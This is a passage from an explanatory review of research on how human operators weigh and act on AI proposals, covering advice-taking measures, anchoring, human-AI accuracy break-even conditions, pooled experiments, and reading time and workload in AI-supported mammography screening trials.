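Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept proposals. The targeted bonus had this effect mostly on the photos that carried it, where people accepted 10% of proposals, compared with 45% on the others. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports the differences as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, a gap that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Accuracy rose most on the photos that suited people, from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus.

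The flat bonus also encouraged cheating. People who had already seen the agent's label could choose to work the case out, enter the same label and collect the extra 3p. The rate of such matching answers was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of these answers reflected honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had done it for the money.

### Measuring how far people move

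Both the odds rule and the effort rule predict when an operator should change their mind. To see what operators actually do, researchers compare their answers from before and after the proposal. When the answers are labels, they can count the switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the operator moves to the agent's label. (Some models of advice reduce this behaviour to a single probability, called adherence.)

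When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an agent's estimate of 60% and settles on 46%. The pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the agent's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. If the adviser is as accurate as the operator and makes independent errors, the best weight is about 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people typically gave advice a weight of only about 0.3.

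Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an agent's estimate on screen. The agent's estimate influenced the second estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first one did. It had more influence under time pressure, as the effort rule would predict, and less on more experienced experts. Because each expert's estimates were at least two weeks apart, some of the change between them may be ordinary inconsistency.

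The measured weight of advice also depends on how researchers calculate it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, before and after seeing advice. Averaged person by person, the weight was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on whether the advice was labelled as coming from a city AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When the researchers fitted one weight to all the forecasts for each source, they got between 0.55 and 0.65, because that method gives more influence to forecasts that began far from the advice. The same people can therefore appear to use advice too little or too much, relative to a benchmark of 0.5.

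Asking people for probabilities shows more clearly where they depart from the ideal. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an agent's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. The agent was right on 76% of the photos. Participants' answers were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the photos before they saw the verdict and 66% after.

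People who were nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the agent agreed with them. People who leaned slightly the other way from the agent shifted by about 8 percentage points. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the agent disagreed. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern under the odds rule. Given how often this agent was right about each age group, someone at 45% who sees "More likely Over 21" should go up by about 24 points, and someone at 2.5% by only about 4.

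The large changes of belief are more reasonable than they look. The odds rule treats a person's starting figure as accurate, but someone who is often sure and often wrong has good reason to retreat when contradicted. On average, these large changes did not alter the verdict, since 31.8% is still on the "under 21" side. The small changes near 50% could alter it, and there people relied on the agent too little. Half the participants had been told how accurate the agent was, and they revised their answers in much the same way as the others.

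### The first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information a person receives. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a high or low number, the anchor, either before or after some background information, and then estimated quantities. Their estimates ended up 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% of the way when the background came first.

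An operator who sees the agent's proposal first anchors on it, while one who has to answer first may cling to their own answer. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a similar effect in pension investment decisions, where most participants moved toward the AI's recommended portfolio but kept considerable weight on their own first choice.

When an anchor is informative, anchoring is hard to distinguish from sensible use of the information. Rosbach and colleagues take the agent's influence on their pathologists as a sign of anchoring, but an ideal operator would also move toward a useful estimate. Evidence that the order of the facts alone changes the answer, as in *Bias by Necessity*, is a stronger sign of anchoring, because the same facts should lead to the same conclusion in either order.

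### Distrust after a visible error

Liu and Sinchaisri describe algorithm aversion as users relying less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors, an idea they trace to Dietvorst and colleagues. Others use the term more broadly to mean rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person.

It is reasonable for an operator to lose some trust in an agent after an error, but how much should depend on the length of the agent's record. Suppose one agent has been right on 80 of 100 cases. One more mistake lowers its record only from 80% to 79%, so an operator who then stops listening to it is overreacting. If a second agent has been right on four of five cases, one more mistake lowers its record from 80% to 67%, and a sharp loss of trust makes more sense. An operator who remembers one embarrassing failure better than dozens of routine successes will treat the first agent like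 the second.

People discount advice from other people too, so a low weight of advice shows aversion to algorithms only if they discount the machine's advice more. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants gave the human expert's advice slightly more weight than either AI's by one calculation, but no more than either AI's by the other. This is weak evidence either way, because all the advice was pre-written and the sources appeared in a fixed order. Other researchers have found a preference for algorithmic advice, known as algorithm appreciation.

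Kovach and colleagues tested whether participants trusted the agent less after it contradicted a firm belief and they hardly changed their minds, presumably because they thought it was wrong. Participants seemed to follow the agent slightly less on the next photo, but the effect almost vanished once the researchers controlled for other factors. Participants never learned the right answers during the task, so they could only suspect an error. A confirmed error might affect them more.

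### Confidence that is easier to learn from

An operator who works with the same agent for long enough could learn when to follow it. How quickly this happens depends partly on how the agent's confidence relates to the operator's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a condition called alignment, a term unrelated here to an AI's values. The condition holds if, whenever the operator and the agent are both at least as confident of a threat in one group of cases as in another, threats are at least as common in the first group.

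Calibration does not guarantee that a threat is more likely to be real when the operator and the agent are both more confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that threats are real 70% of the time when the operator is fairly sure and the agent's figure is 60%, but only 65% of the time when the operator is very sure and the agent's figure is 80%. The agent's figures could still be right on average across all levels of operator confidence, yet they would mislead an operator who sensibly trusts higher confidence more. Earlier work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed that such an operator may never reach the best possible decisions.

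With alignment, the best rule has one threshold for each level of the operator's own confidence, and the operator should act when the agent's confidence is above it. For example, an operator who is very sure of a threat might act when the agent's confidence is above 20%, while one who doubts the threat might act only when it is above 90%.

Alignment makes learning faster because there is less to learn. With four levels of operator confidence and ten levels of agent confidence, there are 40 combinations. Without alignment, the right decision could differ in each of them, and each outcome would be informative only about its own combination. With alignment, there are only four thresholds to learn, one for each level of operator confidence, and each outcome tests every candidate value for one of them. For example, if the agent's confidence was 60% and the threat was real, any threshold below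 60% would have led to the right decision and any threshold of 60% or more to the wrong one.

The paper measures regret, the total value lost over T cases compared with using the best rule from the start. With H levels of operator confidence and B levels of agent confidence, regret without alignment can grow at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), whatever the learning method. With perfect alignment, the paper's method keeps regret to roughly √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B. Having 100 times as many agent confidence levels would make only the first expression larger, by a factor of ten.

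Corvelo Benz and colleagues tried this on records from two earlier studies, one of 703 people playing a card game and one of 471 people doing four tasks such as spotting sarcasm or naming the city in a photo. Alignment was imperfect throughout, but the algorithm that assumed it still performed better while learning than one that treated every combination separately. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the agent's confidence rose.

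The learner in these tests was a computer program working through the records, so the tests do not show that people would learn faster too. The method also requires the true outcome of every case, whatever the operator decided, but radiologists who reject a mammography alert seldom learn the outcome at the time.

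## What the help does to accuracy

Help tends to make operators more accurate when the agent is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Whether it does any good overall depends on the size of the two effects and on how often the agent is right. If the agent is right on a share p of cases, then

operator's accuracy = p × (accuracy where the agent is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy where the agent is wrong)

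Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is right on 80 of every 100 cases. Without help, the operator gets 78% of those 80 right and 63% of the other 20, which comes to 75 correct calls. With help, the operator gets 95% of the 80 and 30% of the 20, or 82 correct calls. The operator gains 13.6 correct calls on the cases the agent got right and loses 6.6 on the cases it got wrong, a net gain of seven.

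A study that reports only the rise from 75% to 82% does not show the loss, and the balance between gain and loss can change after the study ends. If this operator's reactions to right and wrong proposals did not change while the agent's accuracy fell, the benefit would shrink, reaching zero at an agent accuracy of 66%. Below that, the operator would do worse with the agent's help than without it. New scanners at a hospital could push the agent's accuracy below 66% without changing anything on the radiologist's screen.

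The fullest help in the DeepMind fact-checking study similarly raised accuracy a lot when the agent was right and lowered it a lot when the agent was wrong.

### Beating the agent

An employer who could run the agent by itself will also want to know whether the operator adds anything to its 80%. As with the knee MRI scans, the test is whether the operator corrects wrong proposals more often than they reject right ones. Let j be the share of right proposals that the operator rejects and c the share of wrong proposals that the operator corrects. The pair is more accurate than the agent when

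(1 − p) × c > p × j, or c > j × p / (1 − p)

In the example, 80 of every 100 proposals are right and 20 are wrong. The operator rejects 5% of the right proposals, or four, and so has to correct at least four of the wrong ones, or 20%, to break even. The operator corrects six, so the pair's accuracy is 82%.

The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 4 for an agent that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. An operator who rejected one in 20 of the second agent's right proposals would have to correct 95% of its errors to be as accurate as the agent alone. With a much better agent, an operator who rejected right proposals at that rate would lower accuracy even by correcting every error. So as agents improve, operators have to overrule them less often and with better judgment, or they lower the accuracy of the system.

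In the knee MRI study, radiologists rejected 249 of the agent's correct proposals, so they needed to correct 249 of its 306 errors, or 81%, to match its accuracy. They corrected 66%, which left them less accurate than the agent alone.

### Agreement and accuracy

Operators' rate of agreement with the agent is easy to measure because it requires no ground truth, but the same rate can occur with widely different levels of operator accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) make this point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* for a task with two labels and an agent that is right 66.7% of the time.

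If an agent is right on 20 of 30 cases, an operator who accepts those 20 proposals and correctly rejects the other ten scores 100%. An operator who accepts all ten wrong proposals and only ten of the right ones makes ten correct final calls and scores 33.3%. Both operators have an agreement rate of 66.7%.

At 90% agreement, the operator rejects three of the 30 proposals. In the best case, all three were wrong, and the operator makes 23 correct calls, or 76.7%. In the worst case, all three were right, and the operator makes 17 correct calls, or 56.7%. The paper gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which does not follow from its own definition of agreement. At 100% agreement, the operator has the same accuracy as the agent.

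For any two-label task, if r is the rate of agreement and x is the share of all cases in which the operator accepts a right proposal,

accuracy = 1 − p − r + 2x

With the same agent and the same agreement rate, then, two operators can differ only through x, which depends on which proposals they accept.

Accuracy can also rise without the operator getting better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. With this agent, an operator who accepted proposals at random would be right 50% of the time if they accepted half of them, and 63.3% of the time if they accepted 90%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn about such gains from blind adherence in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. They add that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even though one raises agreement and the other lowers it.

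In an invented example, an agent is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the operator accepts 70 of its right proposals and 15 of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. One redesign leads the operator to accept 78 right proposals and 18 wrong ones. Another leads the operator to accept the same 70 right proposals but only 10 wrong ones. Both designs raise accuracy to 80%, but only the second makes the operator better at spotting errors. The operator's agreement with the agent rises from 85% to 96% under the first design and falls to 80% under the second.

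Accuracy and agreement are still related when operators choose sensibly. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who defer to the agent on the cases they feel least sure about. Each extra case on which a worker defers changes expected accuracy by the agent's chance of being right minus the worker's own. That difference starts out positive and later turns negative, so accuracy rises with reliance, peaks when the two chances are equal, and then falls. The peak exists because the model's workers know their own chance of being right on each case, whereas the experiments on advice suggest that real operators know it only roughly.

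### A hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

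On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The results behind the average vary widely, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that kept the screen design and agent accuracy the same across different tasks.

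| Task | People alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To raise accuracy from the agent's 73% to 90%, people must have correctly classified at least 63% of the birds it got wrong. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the agent. This fits the break-even condition, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which proposals to reject.

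Results also differed by the kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in all classification, the pair did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When people made something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been chance. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, and in most of these the person and the AI each judged the whole case before the person chose. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job.

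Whether the AI showed its confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This does not necessarily contradict the DeepMind results, where the contents of the help box mattered a good deal. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average over many tasks, and the studies varied widely in how good the agent was and what its explanations contained.

The 2024 review found signs that journals favour studies in which AI improves on people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. It found no such signs for the comparison with the better party. The review also notes that researchers chose which tasks to study, and these may differ from the tasks for which employers buy such systems. Average accuracy is only one goal, and a person who slightly lowers it may still be worth having if the errors they catch are the serious ones.

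### Newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether the shortfall has faded as AI has improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with whichever of the two did better alone, and in those the pair did worse (g = −0.35).

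The size of that shortfall is uncertain. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers, though it remains statistically significant. AI agents also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. As in 2024, the pool mixes very different tasks, many of which involve no classification.

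This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, and dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model did by itself. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

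### Advice and conversation

The averages do not show where the gains and losses occur. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) examines them question by question. It reanalyses 65,840 answers from 1,621 people in an earlier study, who judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer with an explanation but could not talk to it, as in most classification jobs.

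On every item the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. Nearly all the gains came from people deferring to the AI when it was right. People with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. They also differed widely in how readily they deferred, so a high score with AI could reflect a tendency to trust it and luck in getting accurate advice, as well as skill.

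The original study had reported that the pair beat either party alone. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether this would hold for new questions of the same type by treating the study's questions as a random sample. It held for the two sentiment tasks but not for the logic problems. Studies with few test cases can therefore report complementarity that is specific to those cases.

The results were very different when people could chat with the AI. In a second data set, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and Llama by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

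Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference to the back-and-forth. This is plausible, since someone who can question the agent might expose a mistake. But the two data sets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and no one was randomly assigned to advice or conversation. In the main analysis, people also always worked alone first, so practice could have explained the gain, although a check on further data suggested it did not. Both models are now old. An operator with a few seconds per case may not have time for a conversation.

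### What the operator knows that the agent does not

An agent can be more accurate than the operator on average and still learn from the operator. A physician who examines a patient may notice signs that an X-ray does not capture. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a way to find such cases.

Their method sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm from a chosen family can do much to tell the cases apart. If the physician's judgements still track the outcomes within a group, the physician is using something the algorithms lack. The method then bases its predictions for that group on the physician's judgements, and ignores those judgements in groups where they carry no information about the outcomes.

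Using human judgements reduces the average squared error within a group by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, apart from a small error term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung and the algorithms can do no better than predict 50% for every patient, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If a physician says "yes" for half the group and is right 70% of the time, the covariance between those judgements and the outcome is 0.1. Using the judgements then cuts the error by 0.04, to 0.21.

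On a set of chest X-rays, the physicians did not outperform the algorithms overall, but their judgements improved the predictions for nearly 30% of the patients. A formula combined the two opinions, so nobody had to decide when to trust the agent. The result still matters for an operator who makes the final call, because it shows that people can have the information needed to make the pair more accurate than either alone, even where the agent is better on average. Much of the shortfall in the pooled experiments may come from how people combine the two opinions.

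### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of an agent's help was in breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI.

In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10 (about 7% of the total). The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious regions, but the radiologists were to turn these marks on only after reading the images themselves. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were to recall the women with these scans for further tests unless the finding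 was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists still made the decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women with an extra-high-risk flag (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

Screening also misses interval cancers, which are found before the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted these over the following two years. Their count lets researchers calculate sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that the screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

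| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had more cancers detected, almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial achieved its main aim of showing that interval cancers would not be more than 20% more common with AI.

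The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, while screening found 76 more cancers with AI. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that would not have surfaced within two years if the women had been screened without AI. Some of these would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts.

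### How much came from seeing the proposals

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference in results is good evidence for the Swedish procedure as a whole. It is weaker evidence for the effect of showing proposals to an operator, because the procedure changed several things at once.

The workload fell because the software's score was used to assign each scan to one reader or two. The number of readings would have fallen by about as much if the radiologists had never seen the score.

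The extra cancers are harder to explain that way. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites earlier research in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader alone. Removing the second reader from most scans should therefore have lowered detection, yet it rose by 1.4 per 1,000. Something in the software's help must have more than made up for the missing reader.

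The trial cannot show which part did so. It may have been the marks, which point to places a radiologist might overlook, or the score. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score because they expected it to reduce missed cancers in high-risk scans and false alarms in low-risk ones. The instruction to recall the top 1% and the separate worklist for high-risk scans may also have contributed. The trial's planned outcomes did not include how often radiologists changed their minds when the marks appeared.

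Differences between the radiologists are a less likely explanation, because the same 16 people read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to work on.

Comparing scans with the same score across the two groups would help narrow down the cause of any difference in detection. Scans scoring 10 had two readers in the AI group and would have had two in the standard group, so the number of readers could not explain a difference among them. The software did not score the standard group's scans during the trial, but the researchers planned to store the images, so it should be possible to score them later.

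The trial also had no group screened by the software alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists with this help did better than the software would have done by itself. It shows only that they found more cancers than radiologists without the help.

Two other screening studies help to separate the possible causes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, kept the AI's results from the radiologists during their first reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. A programme can therefore add an agent without detecting fewer cancers, even when the radiologists first read the images without its proposals.

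The same review describes AI-STREAM, a study that comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing proposals. It took place in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each scan, so the AI did not replace a second reader. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's marks and 5.01 without them, a rise of 13.8%, and the recall rate did not change significantly.

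## What the help does to speed and workload

The agent's help can change how many cases reach the operator, how long each one takes, and how much mental effort each decision requires. These do not always change together. The 44% saving in the Swedish trial was in the number of readings, and it does not measure how long each remaining reading took or how tiring it was.

Help that makes an operator both faster and more accurate can still increase the number of errors per hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator takes 60 seconds per case and is right 80% of the time without help, but takes 45 seconds and is right 82% of the time with it. The operator then handles 80 cases an hour instead of 60. Correct decisions rise from 48 to 65.6 an hour, and errors rise from 12 to 14.4.

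The effect on total errors depends on what the employer does with the time saved. If there are only 240 cases, the operator finishes in three hours instead of four and makes 43.2 errors instead of 48. If the employer fills the fourth hour with 80 more cases, the day's errors rise to 57.6. Those 80 cases might otherwise have waited or gone to someone less accurate, so the extra errors are not necessarily a loss.

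### Why help can slow the operator down

A proposal gives the operator more to read and, if it conflicts with the operator's own view, a disagreement to resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator working alone needs 40 seconds per case. Reading the proposal adds 5 seconds, and resolving disagreements adds 60 seconds in 15% of cases, or 9 seconds per case on average. The total is now 54 seconds, so the proposal saves time only if it shortens the operator's first look at the case by more than 14 seconds. It might do that by showing the operator where to look, or because the operator looks less carefully, and timing alone doesn't show which.

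Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, cite an earlier study in which radiologists averaged 79 seconds per task, but 89 seconds when the AI was wrong and they correctly overruled it. Catching the agent's errors is the main reason to have an operator, and it seems to take longer than the average task.

An early experiment on data labelling shows how the delays an agent causes can nearly cancel the time it saves. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had 54 online workers sort messages to a phone company into 21 categories. One group chose from an alphabetical list. The others saw the agent's five most likely labels, with a button that opened the full list. Some of these workers had a weak agent, whose top label was right 44% of the time, and others had a stronger one, whose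 top label was right 59% of the time.

| | No help | Weak agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per message | 9.36 s | 8.81 s | 9.07 s |
| When the worker used only the five labels | – | 6.45 s | 7.21 s |
| When the worker opened the full list | – | 14.65 s | 18.38 s |
| Share of messages where the worker opened it | – | 29% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |

The shortlist saved workers two or three seconds when it contained the label they needed. When it didn't, they lost more time than they had saved elsewhere, because they had to search a list sorted by the agent's confidence rather than alphabetically. Desmond and colleagues suggest keeping an alphabetical list beside the shortlist, which might recover some of the lost time. Suggestions from a language model can also slow annotators down.

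### Reading times in the German programme

The German mammography study PRAIM compared scans that at least one radiologist read in the AI viewer with scans that both radiologists read without it. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

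These figures depend on a statistical adjustment because the scans weren't randomly assigned. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the "normal" tags in the worklist. Some read all the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group, based on who read them and whether the software had tagged them "normal". Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. A check for remaining bias found almost none, but its margin of error was about ten percentage points either way.

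The median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds for a scan with no label, and 99 seconds for a scan with an alert. The tag may not account for the whole 14-second difference between "normal" and unlabeled scans. Scans that the software tags as normal are probably easier to read, so radiologists might have read them faster without the tag. The viewer also let radiologists read the "normal" scans one after another in a separate list, which could have saved time by itself.

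The researchers had no technical means of recording reading times without AI, so the study cannot show whether the tag made anyone faster or whether radiologists with AI spent less time in total.

The number of scans skipped is a poor measure of the time saved, because some scans take longer to read than others. Eisemann and colleagues describe their routing calculation, in which radiologists skip every "normal" scan, as a 56.7% reduction in workload. But those scans took a mean of 39 seconds to read and the others took 67, so skipping them would save only about 43% of the reading time. The Swedish figure may overstate the time saved for the same reason.

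### Reading times elsewhere

Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in working hospitals and clinics. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a saving, which was statistically significant in 13. But when the researchers pooled four comparable studies of CT scans, they found no significant change in reading time. The estimate was a saving of 0.60 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a saving of 2.02 to an increase of 0.82. This interval is too wide to show that AI makes no difference to reading time, and mostly reflects how much results varied between the studies.

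Some of the disagreement comes from how hospitals use the software. In one CT study, the average reading time fell from about seven minutes to five and a half. In another it rose by 33 seconds, because radiologists consulted the AI after finishing their normal reading. The clearest savings came from software that drew the outlines of organs for clinicians to correct, which cut the time by 30% to 51% in three studies. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, but entering a label takes only a click, so a proposed label saves little time unless it also helps the operator decide faster.

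Other systems move urgent scans up the queue, which shortens the wait but not the reading time. At one American hospital in the review, the wait for scans that the software flagged for bleeding in the brain fell from 15 minutes 45 seconds to about 12 minutes. The time radiologists spent reading them rose from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes 14 seconds, though this rise could have been due to chance.

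The evidence in the review is also weak. Seventeen of the 48 studies did not explain how they measured time, and more than half had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

Savings were clearer in two recent experiments. In Goh and colleagues' study, 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms without AI and, after a month's break, read them again with it. Junior residents saved about 20 seconds per case, consultants 10 and senior residents 8. The radiologists saved more time on scans without cancer (18 seconds) than on scans with it (11 seconds), which is encouraging for screening, where nearly all scans are clear. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists cut their median time per case from 6 seconds to 3, with no significant change in accuracy.

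In both experiments, the session with AI always came second. By then the radiologists had seen every case once and had used the recording form for hundreds of cases, so some of the speed may have come from familiarity. A fairer test would have half the radiologists start with AI and half without. In the ultrasound study, radiologists had to draw a box around the lesion in the first session, but in the second they could adjust one the software had drawn, which could explain a good part of the three-second saving. The company that makes the software employed some of the researchers.

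### How much of the job is reading

Saving reading time may reduce a radiologist's total workload only slightly. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the saving for Norway, where two radiologists read each of roughly 247,000 screening mammograms in 2024. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. Allowing a generous minute per reading, they estimated that the readings took 6.5 years of full-time work, or 9% of the work of the country's breast radiologists. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5% of that workforce's time.

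A small rise in recalls could cancel that saving. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. Norway recalls 3.2% of women, which takes 6.2 years of work annually. If AI raised the recall rate to 5.5%, this would grow to 10.8 years, and the extra 4.6 years would exceed the saving of about 3.3. On these figures, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. Neither the German study nor the Swedish trial found a rise nearly that large, so a net saving is likely, though modest. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

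### Mental effort

An operator can finish sooner and still be more tired, but few researchers have checked whether this happens. None of the studies that Wenderott and colleagues reviewed measured mental effort separately from time. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) found 21 studies of clinicians that used standard questionnaires on workload or burnout, but only three were about AI for reading images. Most of the 21 used NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

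The results are mixed. In a German hospital, radiologists reading prostate MRI scans took 23.1 minutes with AI and 15.7 without, yet rated their workload about the same. In an American children's emergency department, staff rated their workload at 43 before the hospital introduced an AI alert for sepsis and 57 afterwards. In an Australian simulation, a decision tool for massive blood transfusions lowered the workload rating from 64.5 with paper guidance to 57.1. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging AI and decision support as very low.

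The reviewers suspect that clinicians swap the effort of producing an answer for the effort of checking one, and they call this checking effort verification burden. This fits Bainbridge's argument about people who monitor machines, but no study in the review measured the burden with a validated instrument. The best evidence of reduced workload comes from software that writes up consultation notes. Like the software that outlines organs, it does work that clinicians would otherwise do by hand.

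### Working against the clock

In an emergency room or an air-defence post, the operator can't choose how long to take. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how time pressure changes the use of help. Their participants played doctors to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant chose one medicine. The best medicine, which accounted for the most symptoms, scored 1, and a correct but less good one scored 0.5.

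The agent proposed the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules. One group saw this help with the puzzle, another saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change, and a third never saw it. A fourth group got a random mixture. To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. When the second clock ran out, it turned red and kept counting, but nothing else happened.

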